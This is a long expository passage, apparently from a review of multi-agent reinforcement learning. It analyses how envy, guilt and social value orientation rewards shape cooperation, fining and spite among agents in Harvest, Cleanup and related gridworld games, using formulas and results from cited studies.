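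Later experiments are consistent with this. When Mohamed and colleagues tuned inequity-averse agents for Cleanup, α was zero in the best setting for agents that saw one another's true rewards, with either three or seven agents. In Wei and colleagues' version, where half of all cleaning attempts failed, both agents in an inequity-averse pair learned to clean in only two of ten runs. In seven runs only one agent cleaned, and in the other run neither cleaned enough to count as a cleaner. However, none of their agents became habitual punishers. All of them, including the inequity-averse ones, soon stopped the random firing of early training.

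### Taking a neighbor's apples

In the Take apples game described earlier, agents averse to earning less than others pressed a button that removed whatever their richer neighbor had not yet collected.

Suppose the agent has 10 apples in its room and the neighbor has 20. If both eat everything, the agent's one-shot utility is 10 − 10α. If the agent presses the button at the start, the neighbor gets nothing and the agent's utility is 10. The agent loses almost nothing by pressing, so almost any positive α makes pressing the better choice. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, a responder has to give up its own share to hurt the proposer.

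Pressing at the start leaves the outcome just as unequal. The agent finishes 10 apples ahead instead of 10 behind, and the total falls from 30 to 10. An agent that wanted equality would wait until the neighbor had eaten 10 apples and then press. An agent with an α but no β has no reason to wait, because it minds being behind but not being ahead.

Hughes and colleagues presented the game as a check that their agents reproduce the fairness preferences seen in human experiments, including harm that selfish rationality can't explain. The result is less reassuring as evidence about safety, because the preference that led agents to police overharvesting in Harvest also led them to destroy a luckier agent's food in this game.

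### When every agent is averse

Mohamed and colleagues, writing in October 2026, tested the preference more stringently. They mainly asked whether agents can cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. They compared selfish learners with agents that received everyone's true rewards and with agents that had to estimate them. An estimating agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it sees happening to others. They combined both true and estimated rewards with several social preferences, including inequity aversion. Their agents with inequity aversion and true rewards are their version of the agents in Hughes and colleagues' study.

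In Harvest, each of the seven agents had its own neural networks, trained for 5 million steps, and could see the whole map, unlike in the 2018 experiments. For each kind of learner, the researchers tested different weights in three independent training runs, each with a different random seed. They scored each setting by its average result minus the standard deviation, which favored settings that worked consistently. They then retrained the best-scoring setting from scratch on eight new seeds and reported only those runs, so that a lucky run during tuning could not inflate the results.

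The table gives results, with 95 percent intervals, for the settings chosen by collective return. Nash welfare is a geometric average of the agents' earnings, with losses counted as zero. It equals the ordinary average if all agents earn the same and drops toward zero if most earn nothing.

| Learner (seven agents) | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest-earning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 ± 2 | 30.1 ± 0.2 | 27.9 ± 0.7 |
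| Inequity aversion, true rewards | −1,935 ± 4,576 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | −771 ± 1,821 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 271 ± 66 | 15.2 ± 5.3 | 0.3 ± 0.7 |

A total of −1,935 means that agents were fining one another, but the interval around it is wide, from about −6,500 to 2,600. It includes the selfish learners' 211, and its upper end is more than three times what any learner in the study achieved. Collective return alone therefore doesn't show that inequity aversion makes groups worse off on average.

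If no run ended with a positive total, the width of the interval implies that a single run accounts for practically the whole loss. The half-width of 4,576 is 2.365 times the mean, and 2.365 is the multiplier for a 95 percent interval with eight runs, so the standard error is the same size as the mean. The numbers fit one run at about −15,500 and seven at about zero. A loss of 15,500 points takes roughly 300 hits per episode, or one every three or four steps. The figures for the lowest-earning agent show the same pattern.

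This reading agrees with Mohamed and colleagues' description of these agents, which "almost stop harvesting or fire at one another." The heavy fining probably comes from one run in eight. The failure to harvest is much better established, because Nash welfare was 0.2 with a tiny interval, against 30 for selfish agents. Another setting, chosen during tuning for its Nash welfare, ended much the same way, at −1,678 ± 3,990. If a setting leads to a beam fight in one run out of eight, there is a two-in-three chance that none of the three tuning runs will show it, so tuning is a weak safeguard against rare disasters.

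Both outcomes could have the same cause. If every agent is averse to earning less than others, any agent that eats becomes a target. Agents that keep losing 50 points after eating may learn to stop eating apples. Once nobody eats, nobody earns anything or gets ahead, so the agents have no reason to fire.

The fighting can also continue. Suppose seven agents have 10 points each and one hits another by accident. The target drops to −40, about 50 points behind the other six. If its α is high enough, it gains by hitting each of them in turn, and every agent it hits then has the same reason to fire at those still ahead. The exchange can continue until all seven are at a similar level, and another stray shot can restart it. A selfish agent has no such reason to hit back. This may be why a single averse agent among selfish ones could police Harvest without starting a fight, although groups of five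 averse agents also did well in the 2018 experiments.

### A weaker alpha

The agents in the last row of the table were also penalized for earning less than others, yet they kept harvesting. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty. Tuning had selected a smaller α for these agents, which left them little reason to fire.

A small enough α has this effect because an agent loses 1 point for each hit however weak its preference is, so below some value of α the relief is smaller than the loss. With seven agents and the illustrative decay used earlier, α has to be above about 0.16 for firing at a rival with a steady 1-point lead to be worthwhile, and above about 0.013 even if the rival is far ahead. Tuning selected an α of 0.003 for the same kind of learner in Cleanup, also with seven agents. At that level an agent still loses a little whenever others do better, but using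 the fining beam never brings enough relief to make up for the lost point.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of α, because the two kinds of agents also differed in other ways. The estimating agents worked from predicted rewards, and those predictions were poor in Harvest, where the large fine dominated what the reward model learned. They also used a look-ahead, which added each agent's expected future earnings to the comparison, so an agent with good prospects counted as better off than one that had eaten more. The weaker penalty didn't make the group fair either. The group earned somewhat more in total than selfish agents did, but its poorest agent earned almost nothing.

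Another version had the same negative weight on richer agents but produced no fighting. The comparison changed how strongly each agent's policy update responded to its own and other agents' results, but not the reward itself. Those agents finished at 212 ± 3, about the same as selfish learners. Being behind didn't lower their reward, so they had no penalty to reduce by hitting a leader.

Agents with the weaker penalty did not always stay peaceful. In a follow-up with a limited view, networks with memory and nearly three times as much training, one of their two settings collapsed into beam fights. With nine agents instead of seven, their average collective return was −5,735, while that of inequity-averse agents with true rewards was −12,818, which amounts to at least 250 hits per episode on average. Envy can't fully explain these losses, because nearly every learner with a social preference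 ended far below zero in groups of nine, including some that valued others' rewards positively.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that an averse agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but say they have not isolated the mechanism. The simplest version of this idea fits poorly with the formula, in which the weight on each richer agent falls from α/6 to α/8 as the group grows from seven to nine. But a leader among nine has eight possible attackers instead of six. The researchers also tuned the weights separately for each group size, so α may have been different in the larger groups.

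## Aversion to earning more than others

An agent averse to earning more than others loses reward whenever it is ahead, so it has a reason not to harm agents that have earned less. In Cleanup, this preference got agents to clean the river without heavy fining, which aversion to earning less had failed to do. It can also restrain an agent that would otherwise punish too heavily. But if the preference is too strong, agents may refuse to eat, and the group ends up with nothing even though nobody attacks.

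Hughes and colleagues use "guilt" as shorthand for this aversion and "envy" for aversion to earning less than others. Here the words mean only the β and α penalties, respectively.

### A positive weight on whoever is behind

With two players, *Social Preferences and Cooperation* gives the utility of a player who is ahead as

U = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

The weight on the rival's payoff, relative to the agent's own, is β/(1 − β), which is positive for any β between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has 10 points, its rival has 0, and β is 0.2. If the agent hits the rival with the fining beam, the agent has 9 points and the rival has −50. The agent's utility falls by 1 for the hit and by another 49 × 0.2 = 9.8 because its lead has grown from 10 to 59.

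An agent with guilt and no envy therefore never gains from a rival's loss in itself, but it may still harm a rival to get the apples the rival would have collected. In the earlier time-out example, the shooter gave up 0.6 apples to aim and collected the five its rival missed. If the shooter is already ahead, the shot is worthwhile as long as β is below about 0.47.

Guilt can also restrain an agent that has envy. In the previous section, an agent with 10 points and an α of 0.5 fired at a rival with 20, which raised its utility from 5 to 9. The payoffs after the shot were (9, −30), so the shooter ended up 39 points ahead. With guilt included, its utility after firing is 9 − 39β, which is lower than the original 5 once β exceeds 4/39, or about 0.10. Guilt deters the shot only because it leaves the rival behind the shooter. If the fine were 11, both agents would end up with 9 points, and no value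 of β would deter the shot.

More generally, if the rival is ahead by g points and g is less than 49, an agent gains by firing when α × g is greater than 1 + β × (49 − g). The table shows how large the rival's lead must be for this to happen.

| α | β | Smallest lead worth firing at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 19 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.7 |

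In a game that lasts many steps, the shooter incurs a guilt penalty for the overshoot at every step until its target recovers. With the decay used earlier and a rival that has a steady 1-point lead, a hit reduces the shooter's envy penalty by about 37α but adds about 412β in guilt. A β of about 0.04 is enough to stop an agent with an α of 0.5 from shooting, and a β of about 0.45 is enough for an agent with an α of 5.

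Guilt doesn't prevent retaliation. Suppose two agents have 10 points each and one hits the other by accident, leaving them with 9 and −40. If the target fires back, both have −41. This closes the gap without putting the target ahead, so β has no effect, and firing back raises the target's utility for any α above 1/49. The same is true against any rival at least 49 points ahead.

### How much guilt people have

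Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles that fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to people's choices. The average α was 0.467 (95 percent interval 0.302 to 0.642), and the average β was 0.331 (0.266 to 0.396). A person with these weights would use the fining beam only on someone at least 22 points ahead. A person with the same envy but no guilt would use it on someone just over 2 points ahead.

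If only envy counts, as in the earlier result, 70 percent of the people in Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population would fire at someone 3 points ahead. But Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that β, the weight on guilt, is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for another 30 percent and 0.6 for the rest. If the people without guilt are the same ones who have no envy, nobody in that population would fire.

Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead has less support. α was larger than β in only 57 of the 140 pairs of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi collected. About 40 percent of the α estimates were zero or negative, compared with 15 percent of the β estimates. When they corrected for possible publication bias, the average α (0.340) fell below the average β (0.400). Results also varied widely between studies and between individuals, so the averages do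 not describe a typical person. A broader review, *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2025), concludes that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind.

### Cleaning the river without fines

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Guilt lowers the defector's utility to 4 − 4β, so if β is above 0.25, the player does better to cooperate and get 3. This removes greed as a reason to defect. Fear remains a reason, because a player facing a defector is never ahead, so guilt doesn't change its utility. It still gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

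This fits what trained agents did. SocialJax found that agents defect in Cleanup mainly out of greed and in Harvest mainly out of fear. When Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with guilt in Cleanup, two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large return without the heavy losses to fines that came with envy in Harvest.

Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it creates apples for others to eat. By a rough calculation, an agent that eats an apple while ahead of everybody adds about 9.2β to its discounted penalties with the decay used earlier, because the apple stays in its smoothed reward for some time. If β is 0.05, which gave their strongest results, the agent's net gain from the apple is only about 0.54. When one of four poorer agents eats an apple instead, the leader's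 discounted penalties fall by about 0.11. The leader therefore gains by going to clean the river if the others get at least five extra apples for each one it gives up.

Guilt doesn't fully explain why the same two agents would keep cleaning, since a cleaner has no guilt left to reduce once it earns less than the others. It may continue because it would run out of apples too if nobody cleaned.

In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons. First, who is ahead depends on the exact arrangement of apples, which changes quickly, so the penalty is a noisy signal of whether an agent is overharvesting. Second, the order in which agents learn matters, because a defector's guilt grows with the number of cooperators it is ahead of and is zero among equally greedy defectors. As the previous section explained, agents first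 learn greedy eating in Harvest but some cooperation in Cleanup.

### Giving apples away

Hughes and colleagues also tested guilt in two small games related to Take apples, the game in which envious agents destroyed a richer neighbor's food. In both new games, two agents are in separate rooms, and only the agent on the left has a button.

In Give apples, the left agent starts with twice as many apples as the right one, and pressing the button adds apples to the right room without affecting the left agent's supply. In Dictate apples, the left agent starts with all the apples, and pressing the button sends its uneaten apples to the other room. Selfish agents did not press the button in either game. Agents with guilt pressed it significantly more often in both, although in Dictate apples this could only reduce their own extrinsic reward.

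In the first game, giving takes nothing from the giver, so any positive β is a reason to press. In the second, if the players' totals are compared only once, at the end, an agent with a β below 0.5 does best to keep everything, and one with a β above 0.5 does best to share equally. People are less sharply divided, and Hughes and colleagues note that most people in laboratory versions give away between 10 and 50 percent. If an agent is instead penalized for its lead at every step, a much smaller β can be enough to make it share.

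### Easy to exploit

A single envious agent could make the apples last in Harvest, but guilt works in Cleanup only if most of the group has it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" for this reason. An agent without guilt can stay in the field and eat while the others clean. The cleaners fall behind, and guilt neither penalizes them for being behind nor gives them a motive to fine the free rider. They don't take revenge, but they also have no way to make the free rider contribute. This leaves open whether a few envious agents could protect a guilty majority.

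Exploitation can persist even when every agent feels guilt. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents in Escape Room, a game in which three of five agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever so that the other two can leave and earn 10 points each. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. Agents with a β of 1 and no envy reached the maximum total of 17 points, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode. The comparison of earnings restarted with each episode, so the two winners carried no guilt over from earlier ones.

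### Agents that stop eating

When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in Cleanup a strong penalty for earning more than others and let them see one another's true rewards, the agents stopped eating apples. Groups of five harvested nothing in any tuning run, so the researchers chose a weak penalty.

Fehr and Schmidt kept β below 1, but the limit is much lower in a game with smoothed rewards. If eating an apple while ahead of everybody brings a penalty of 9.2β, the apple is not worth eating when β is above about 0.11. All agents start an episode with nothing, so the first to eat is immediately ahead of everyone. If the penalty is larger than the reward from the apple, each agent does better to wait for another to eat first.

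For the same reason, one can't copy human weights directly into such a game. With this decay, a β of 0.331 per step would stop any leader from eating. Dividing the human averages by 9.2 gives a β of about 0.036 and an α of about 0.05. This β is close to the 0.05 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues and the 0.03 that Mohamed and colleagues selected by tuning for groups of three and seven. The α of 5 that Hughes and colleagues used is about a hundred times the scaled human value. These ratios depend on the assumed decay, but the gap is so large that agents with such an α are a poor model of ordinary human envy.

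Another explanation for the collapse, from Mohamed and colleagues, is that smoothed rewards make a cleaner look poorer than it is. To correct this, they used the look-ahead from the previous section, which adds expected future earnings to the smoothed reward. Each agent estimates another's future earnings by judging how well it would do in that position. They scaled the two parts to match, so with the decay used here, an agent that eats an apple every five steps has a smoothed reward of about 2, and the prospect of continuing at that rate adds about 2 more.

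The table gives results for five agents in Cleanup, with 95 percent intervals.

| Learner (five agents) | Collective return | Nash welfare | Lowest-earning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 ± 198 | 37 ± 30 | 5 ± 5 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards, weak penalty | 964 ± 107 | 178 ± 21 | 96 ± 18 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 270 ± 19 | 252 ± 23 |

The agents with the look-ahead each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Without the look-ahead, agents with estimated rewards produced about half as much. Groups of five agents that saw true rewards and simply valued one another's rewards earned more in total, 1,530 points, but their poorest agent earned nothing.

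It is less certain that the look-ahead works by correcting a misjudgment about cleaners. The correction works only if a cleaner's prospects are better than an eater's, because adding equal prospects to both leaves the gap between them unchanged. The look-ahead also didn't help at every group size. Groups of seven agents with a β of 0.1 and estimated rewards earned 1,069 points without it and 1,006 with it. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their explanation directly.

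When each agent could see only a 15-by-15-square window, the look-ahead reduced average earnings from 111 points to zero for agents without memory that used estimated rewards, and from 573 to zero for agents that saw true rewards. The reward estimates were still accurate, so Mohamed and colleagues attribute the drop to the predictions of future reward, which agents now had to make from another agent's view of a different part of the map. An agent could then hold back because it wrongly judged itself to be ahead.

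### Guilt about causing a loss

The penalties so far depend on which agent is ahead, regardless of what caused the gap. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead describes agents that are penalized when their choice turns out badly for a partner. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery on behalf of both. If the chooser takes the lottery and the partner gets less than the lottery's average payoff, the chooser loses that shortfall multiplied by a guilt weight. The penalty is the same even if the chooser did worse than the partner.

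Mehta and Shah took the weight from an experiment in which 40 people made similar choices and regularly rated their happiness. They compared how participants' happiness changed after a partner's bad outcome when the participant had made the choice with how it changed when the partner had. The difference gave a weight of 1.118. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, close to the 48.4 percent for people choosing for themselves and a partner. Selfish agents chose it 10.1 percent of the time, and agents with a weight of 1 chose it 39.8 percent.

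The match is weak evidence that the agents have a human amount of guilt. The weight's standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt (p = 0.44). The weight is measured in happiness points per bad outcome, but the game applies it to payoff points, and nothing suggests that the two scales should agree. Each result comes from a single training run. People may also choose the safe option because they dislike risk, and the agents' reward does not include risk aversion.

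The form of the penalty is more promising than the number. If an agent lost w for every point it took from another, each hit with the fining beam would reduce its utility by 50w, whether it was ahead or behind. A w of about 0.47 would be enough to stop an agent with an α of 0.5 from firing at a rival far ahead of it, a case where ordinary guilt has no effect. Mehta and Shah's game has no fining beam, so this is a prediction from the formula.

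### Comparing help instead of earnings

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, kept the form of the inequity penalty but had agents in Cleanup compare how much they had recently cleaned. An agent received a large penalty (weight 2.4 to 3.0) for cleaning less than the group average and a small one (weight 0.16 to 0.20) for cleaning more. The large penalty has much the same effect as guilt, since an agent that cleans less than the others usually eats more.

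One study tested whether agents and people clean more when they can see who has contributed. The anonymous condition added heavy noise to the agents' information about cleaning. The 120 human players took part in groups of five, and in the anonymous condition they couldn't tell the others apart or see their cleaning records.

| | Group return, identifiable | Group return, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
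| Agents | 604 | 339 |
| People | 1,227 | 982 |

The agents and people played with different settings, so only the comparisons within each row are meaningful. Both groups cleaned more when identifiable, and did so by taking turns at the river.

This comparison removes the direct motive for fining. A fine takes 50 points from the target and one from the shooter, but it doesn't change the target's cleaning record, so the shooter's social penalty stays the same. An agent therefore has no reason to fine neighbors for earning more than it has. Agents in these experiments could fine each other, but the researchers didn't vary this ability, so the results don't show how much the new comparison reduced fining.

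The motive to harm could return if an agent can stop others from helping. Suppose the game had a time-out beam that made a cleaner miss 25 steps. In this model, the record of past cleaning decays by 3 percent per step, so a record of 10 would drop to 4.7, lowering the average of a group of five by about 1.1. An agent that had cleaned less than average would then lose about 2.9 fewer points per step than if the cleaner's record had stayed at 10. That difference is more than the agent could earn by eating an apple at every step. The agent would gain most by removing the group's best cleaner. The agents in the 2025 study by Hughes and colleagues could only fine one another, so they could not have learned this.

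## Social value orientation as a weight and as a target

Envy and guilt are separate penalties, each with its own weight, whereas social value orientation (SVO) uses a single angle to express how an agent values others' outcomes relative to its own. Researchers have turned this angle into a reward in two ways, which differ in when an agent gains from harming others. In the first, the angle sets how much others' rewards count, and an agent gains from the harm itself only when the angle is negative. In the second, the angle is a target for how rewards are divided, so even an agent with an angle that psychologists call prosocial can gain by hurting others who earn more than it does.

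### The ring and the slider

Social psychologists represent a person's social value orientation as a direction on a ring, with the person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and someone else's on the vertical axis. An individualistic person, at 0 degrees, cares only about their own outcome. At 45 degrees, the prosocial direction, both outcomes count equally, and at 90 degrees, the altruistic direction, only the other person's outcome counts. Competitive people have negative angles. Someone at −45 degrees wants the largest possible lead, so they value a point lost by the other person as much as a point gained for themselves.

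The slider measure is a common test of social value orientation. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) describes it as six items, in each of which a person picks one of nine ways to divide points with someone else. In one item, the choices range from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. To get the score, one subtracts 50 from both the average amount given and the average amount kept, divides the first result by the second, and takes the arctangent.

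*Future of nature, our future* reports how many people in a Polish and a Swedish sample fell into each category.

| Type | Slider score | Poles (150) | Swedes (151) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | above 57.15° | 1 | 2 |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | 116 | 126 |
| Individualistic | −12.04° to 22.45° | 33 | 21 |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | 0 | 2 |

Competitive people seem to be very rare, but the slider can't detect mild spite. In one item, the choices run from 85 for oneself and 15 for the other person up to 100 and 50. Choosing the low end gives up 15 points to take away 35, which appeals only to someone who values each point the other person loses at more than about 0.4 of a point of their own. A person with a weight of −0.03 would take the 100. They would show ill will only in the item where their own payoff is always 85, and would score about −8 degrees, well inside the individualistic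 range. Yet that weight is enough to make the fining beam worthwhile.

The Triple Dominance Measure, another common test, has the same limitation. In an example from *Wherefore art thou competitors*, the individualistic option gives 540 points to oneself and 280 to the other person, and the competitive one gives 480 and 80. Someone who chooses the competitive option gives up 60 points to take 200 from the other person, which requires a weight below −0.3. These tests show that few people will give up a lot to hurt a stranger, but not how many would do it if they lost as little as an agent does by firing the fining beam.

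Slider scores can't be copied directly into agents either. They run only from −16.26 to 61.39 degrees, because the six items don't allow more extreme averages. Someone at −45 degrees on the ring scores −16.26, and a pure altruist scores 61.39 instead of 90.

A longer version of the slider has nine extra items for prosocial people. According to *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners*, these items measure how far a person tries to minimize inequality or to maximize the joint payoff. Suppose a prosocial person has 10 points and can decide whether a stranger gets 10 or 20. They would choose 10 to minimize inequality or 20 to maximize the joint payoff. The two SVO formulas for learning agents differ in the same way.

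### An angle as a weight

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used the angle as a weight:

reward = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × average reward of the others

Wei and colleagues also describe SVO as a pair of weights and treat fairness as a separate preference. Mohamed and colleagues apply the weights to smoothed rewards.

The weight on the others' average reward, relative to the agent's own reward, is the tangent of the angle. With two agents, the earlier threshold of −0.02 for the fining beam corresponds to −1.15 degrees. To cross this threshold in larger groups, the angle must be more negative, below about −4.6 degrees with five agents and −10.2 degrees with ten. At exactly 0 degrees, the agent is a plain selfish learner.

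Positive angles can resolve a social dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the opening section, a player with an angle above 18.4 degrees does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The weight removes greed and fear at the same angle, whereas guilt removes only greed. The weight also doesn't need smoothed rewards, because it adds rewards instead of comparing them.

A large enough angle also discourages by-product harm. McKee, Bai and Fiske trained pairs of agents in Coins, a game in which each agent has its own color. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. Taking such a coin is worthwhile for any agent with an angle below 26.6 degrees. Agents at 0 degrees took coins of both colors, and their joint return stayed around zero. Agents at 45 degrees learned to leave each other's coins alone.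 People who played with these agents rated the 45-degree ones as warmer and preferred them as partners.

Fewer experiments have used negative angles. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents at −15 degrees alongside others at 0 degrees and above. In one of their games, five agents eat mushrooms of different colors. An agent that eats an orange mushroom, which the researchers call spiteful, loses 0.1 points and waits 15 steps. Each red mushroom, worth 1 point to whoever eats it, then disappears with probability 0.25. Agents with low or negative angles ate some of the orange mushrooms.

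This is weaker evidence of spite than it seems. In a group of five, an agent at −15 degrees values a point lost by one other agent only as much as gaining about 0.07 points itself. Ignoring regrowth, destroying red mushrooms can therefore benefit the agent only if it would otherwise have eaten fewer than about 6 percent of them. An agent at 0 degrees has no reason to destroy them, so some of the eating was probably accidental. An agent at −15 degrees would have a much stronger motive to use the fining beam, since each hit would raise its reward by about 2.3.

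### An angle as a target

When McKee and colleagues introduced SVO for learning agents in 2020, they used the angle as a target. An agent's observed angle depends on how rewards are divided between it and the others:

observed angle = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

reward = own reward − k × |target angle − observed angle|

The number k sets the strength of the penalty. The observed angle is calculated from smoothed rewards. It is 45 degrees if an agent earns as much as the others on average, and 0 degrees if the agent earns everything.

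Suppose an agent has 10 points and the others average 20, which makes its observed angle 63.4 degrees. The table shows what the agent would gain or lose if it could reduce the others' average without losing any points itself. A higher reward is better under the weight formula, and a smaller distance from the target is better under the target formula.

| Agent's angle | Measure | Others at 20 | Others at 10 | Others at 0 |
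|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Reward (weight formula) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0° | Distance (target formula) | 63.4° | 45° | 0° |
| 45° | Reward (weight formula) | 21.2 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 45° | Distance (target formula) | 18.4° | 0° | 45° |
| 90° | Reward (weight formula) | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 90° | Distance (target formula) | 26.6° | 45° | 90° |

Under the weight formula, none of these agents gains from the others' losses. Under the target formula, an agent with a target of 45 degrees gains by reducing the others' rewards to the level of its own, and an agent with a target of 0 degrees gains by reducing them to zero. Only an agent with a target of 90 degrees never gains from this kind of harm, as long as all rewards are positive.

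An agent gains from the others' losses whenever their average reward, divided by its own, exceeds the tangent of its target. This threshold is 1 for a target of 45 degrees and about 3.7 for 75 degrees. An agent with a target of 75 degrees would tolerate a good deal of inequality, but it too would have a reason to hurt the others if it spent its time cleaning the river and ate one apple for every five that each of them ate.

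A target of 45 degrees resembles having both envy and guilt, but the penalty depends on the ratio of rewards, so an agent with 10 points when the others average 20 gets the same penalty as one with 100 when they average 200. The penalty also has an upper limit, whereas an envy penalty grows with the gap. Because the agent compares itself only with the average, it gets no penalty if it has 10 points while one neighbor has 20 and another has none.

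The fining beam is usually too destructive to bring an agent closer to its target. In the earlier two-agent example, a shot changes the points from (10, 20) to (9, −30). This moves the shooter's observed angle from 63.4 to −73.3 degrees, further from a target of either 45 or 0. In a group of five, a hit lowers the others' average by only 12.5, so firing can help if the others average 20. But with the decay used earlier, smoothed rewards in Harvest are closer to 1 or 2, so a single hit would push the average far below zero. Under this formula, agents therefore have a stronger motive to harm when their weapons do less damage.

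Negative rewards cause a further problem. Demir and colleagues point out that an agent's observed angle is negative both when it gains while the others lose and when it loses while they gain. The first case looks selfish and the second altruistic, but the formula doesn't distinguish them. The ordinary arctangent also doesn't distinguish two losses from two gains. In the earlier example of retaliation, the victim of an accidental fine fires back and brings both agents to −41. Its observed angle is then 45 degrees, as if both had earned 41 points.

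Even the exception for altruists fails here. If an agent with a target of 90 degrees fires at its only rival before either has earned anything, the shooter has −1 point and the rival has −50, so the shooter's observed angle is 88.9 degrees, almost its target. These are predictions from the formula as written, and an arctangent that tracks signs would avoid them. The altruistic populations that McKee and colleagues trained ended with high returns, so they can't have been fining one another much by then.

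### Agents with a target of 0 degrees

The selfish agents that McKee and colleagues trained, described in the opening section, were individualistic, with a target of 0 degrees. They were not quite plain learners, because the target formula is purely selfish only if k is zero. McKee and colleagues set k to 0.2 for their Harvest variant and 0.1 for Cleanup after testing populations of altruistic agents, and they describe no exception for the individualistic populations.

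The penalty is small at each step but adds up. If the angles in the formula are in radians, an individualistic agent in the Harvest variant that earns as much as the others loses about 0.16 points per step, or 157 over a 1,000-step episode. The average agent in these populations finished with about 118 points from the game. If the angles are in degrees, the penalty would be 57 times larger.

This makes the individualistic populations an imperfect baseline. In Cleanup, an individualistic agent that cleans the river grows apples for others, which moves it further from its target. Its failure to clean may reflect more than selfishness. In the Harvest variant, it has an extra reason to eat a patch's last apple, because depriving its neighbors of future apples moves it closer to its target. Fining doesn't have this effect. If five agents each have a smoothed reward of 1.5, a hit moves the shooter's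 observed angle from 45 to about −87 degrees, which is further from the target of 0. This fits the finding that these agents learned to stop fining, although plain selfish learners would also have stopped.

### Unequal pay in Harvest

Rules that compare rewards are based on the assumption that an agent earning more than its neighbors is probably taking too much. Demir and colleagues tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They put ten agents in Harvest and gave five of them 0.5 points per apple and the other five 1.5. Every agent had a 25-step time-out beam. They trained selfish learners, SVO agents with a target of 45 degrees, and agents averse to inequity in both directions, with ten runs of each. When all agents received the same reward per apple in Harvest, they found that both social preferences improved on selfish learning.

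With unequal pay, the selfish agents overharvested, and the low-paid ones fired more often. The SVO agents produced the gap in time-outs mentioned earlier. Demir and colleagues attribute that gap to low-paid agents aiming at high-paid ones.

The target formula gives the low-paid agents a reason to do this. Suppose all ten agents eat equally often, so that the low-paid ones have a smoothed reward of 1 and the high-paid ones 3. For a low-paid agent, the other nine average 2.11, so its observed angle is 64.7 degrees. If one high-paid agent's smoothed reward falls to zero during a long time-out, the angle drops to 60.6 degrees, closer to the target of 45. If another low-paid agent's reward fell to zero instead, the angle would drop only to 63.4 degrees. A high-paid agent starts at 32.2 degrees and moves further from its target whenever any other agent loses reward. The low-paid agents have this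 incentive even though the high-paid ones eat no more apples than they do.

The strength of this motive depends on whether the angle is measured in degrees or radians. Demir and colleagues used a k of 0.02. If the angle is in degrees, putting a high-reward agent in time-out reduces a low-reward agent's penalty by roughly 2 points in total, as much as the low-reward agent earns from four apples. In radians, the reduction is only about 0.03 points, which would hardly be enough to explain the targeting.

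The evidence for targeting is also indirect, because Demir and colleagues inferred it from time-outs, not from a record of who hit whom. One group may have been timed out more often simply because it was within range more often. They explain low peace among high-paid agents under inequity aversion in a similar way, saying that the low-paid agents weren't in the area where apples grow.

Those low-reward inequity-averse agents had stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples and kept putting each other in time-out. Demir and colleagues attribute the inactivity to the heavy penalty for falling behind (α = 3). In the example above, a low-reward agent would lose about 3.3 points per step, while an apple gives it only 0.5.

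However, a large α should make eating more attractive, because each apple a low-reward agent eats narrows the gap and lowers its future penalties. The agents more likely stood still because they failed to learn this. They received a heavy penalty at nearly every step, which may have made the small effect of eating one apple hard to detect. If so, they did little harm because they had stopped functioning, and their low use of the beam isn't evidence of goodwill.

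### Rating each agent on its own scale

Demir and colleagues address this by judging each agent on how well it is doing relative to its own possible outcomes. In their example, one of two prisoners always gets five extra years because of a prior conviction. If both cooperate, they get 1 and 6 years. A direct comparison makes the second prisoner look badly treated by the first. But the first could have received anywhere from 0 to 3 years and the second from 5 to 8, so each is two-thirds of the way from their worst outcome to their best.

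In Harvest, the researchers rescale each agent's smoothed reward so that its lowest value so far becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Suppose a low-reward agent's smoothed reward is 1 and has ranged from 0 to 2, while a high-reward agent's is 3 and has ranged from 0 to 6. Both rescale to 0.5, so the observed angle is 45 degrees and the low-reward agent has no reason to attack.

They also gave agents with more influence on the environment a stronger social penalty, so the SVO penalty in Harvest is 1.5 times as strong for high-paid agents as for low-paid ones. And they limited each agent to reading the scores of the agents it can see, which pass on their latest estimates for agents that are out of view.

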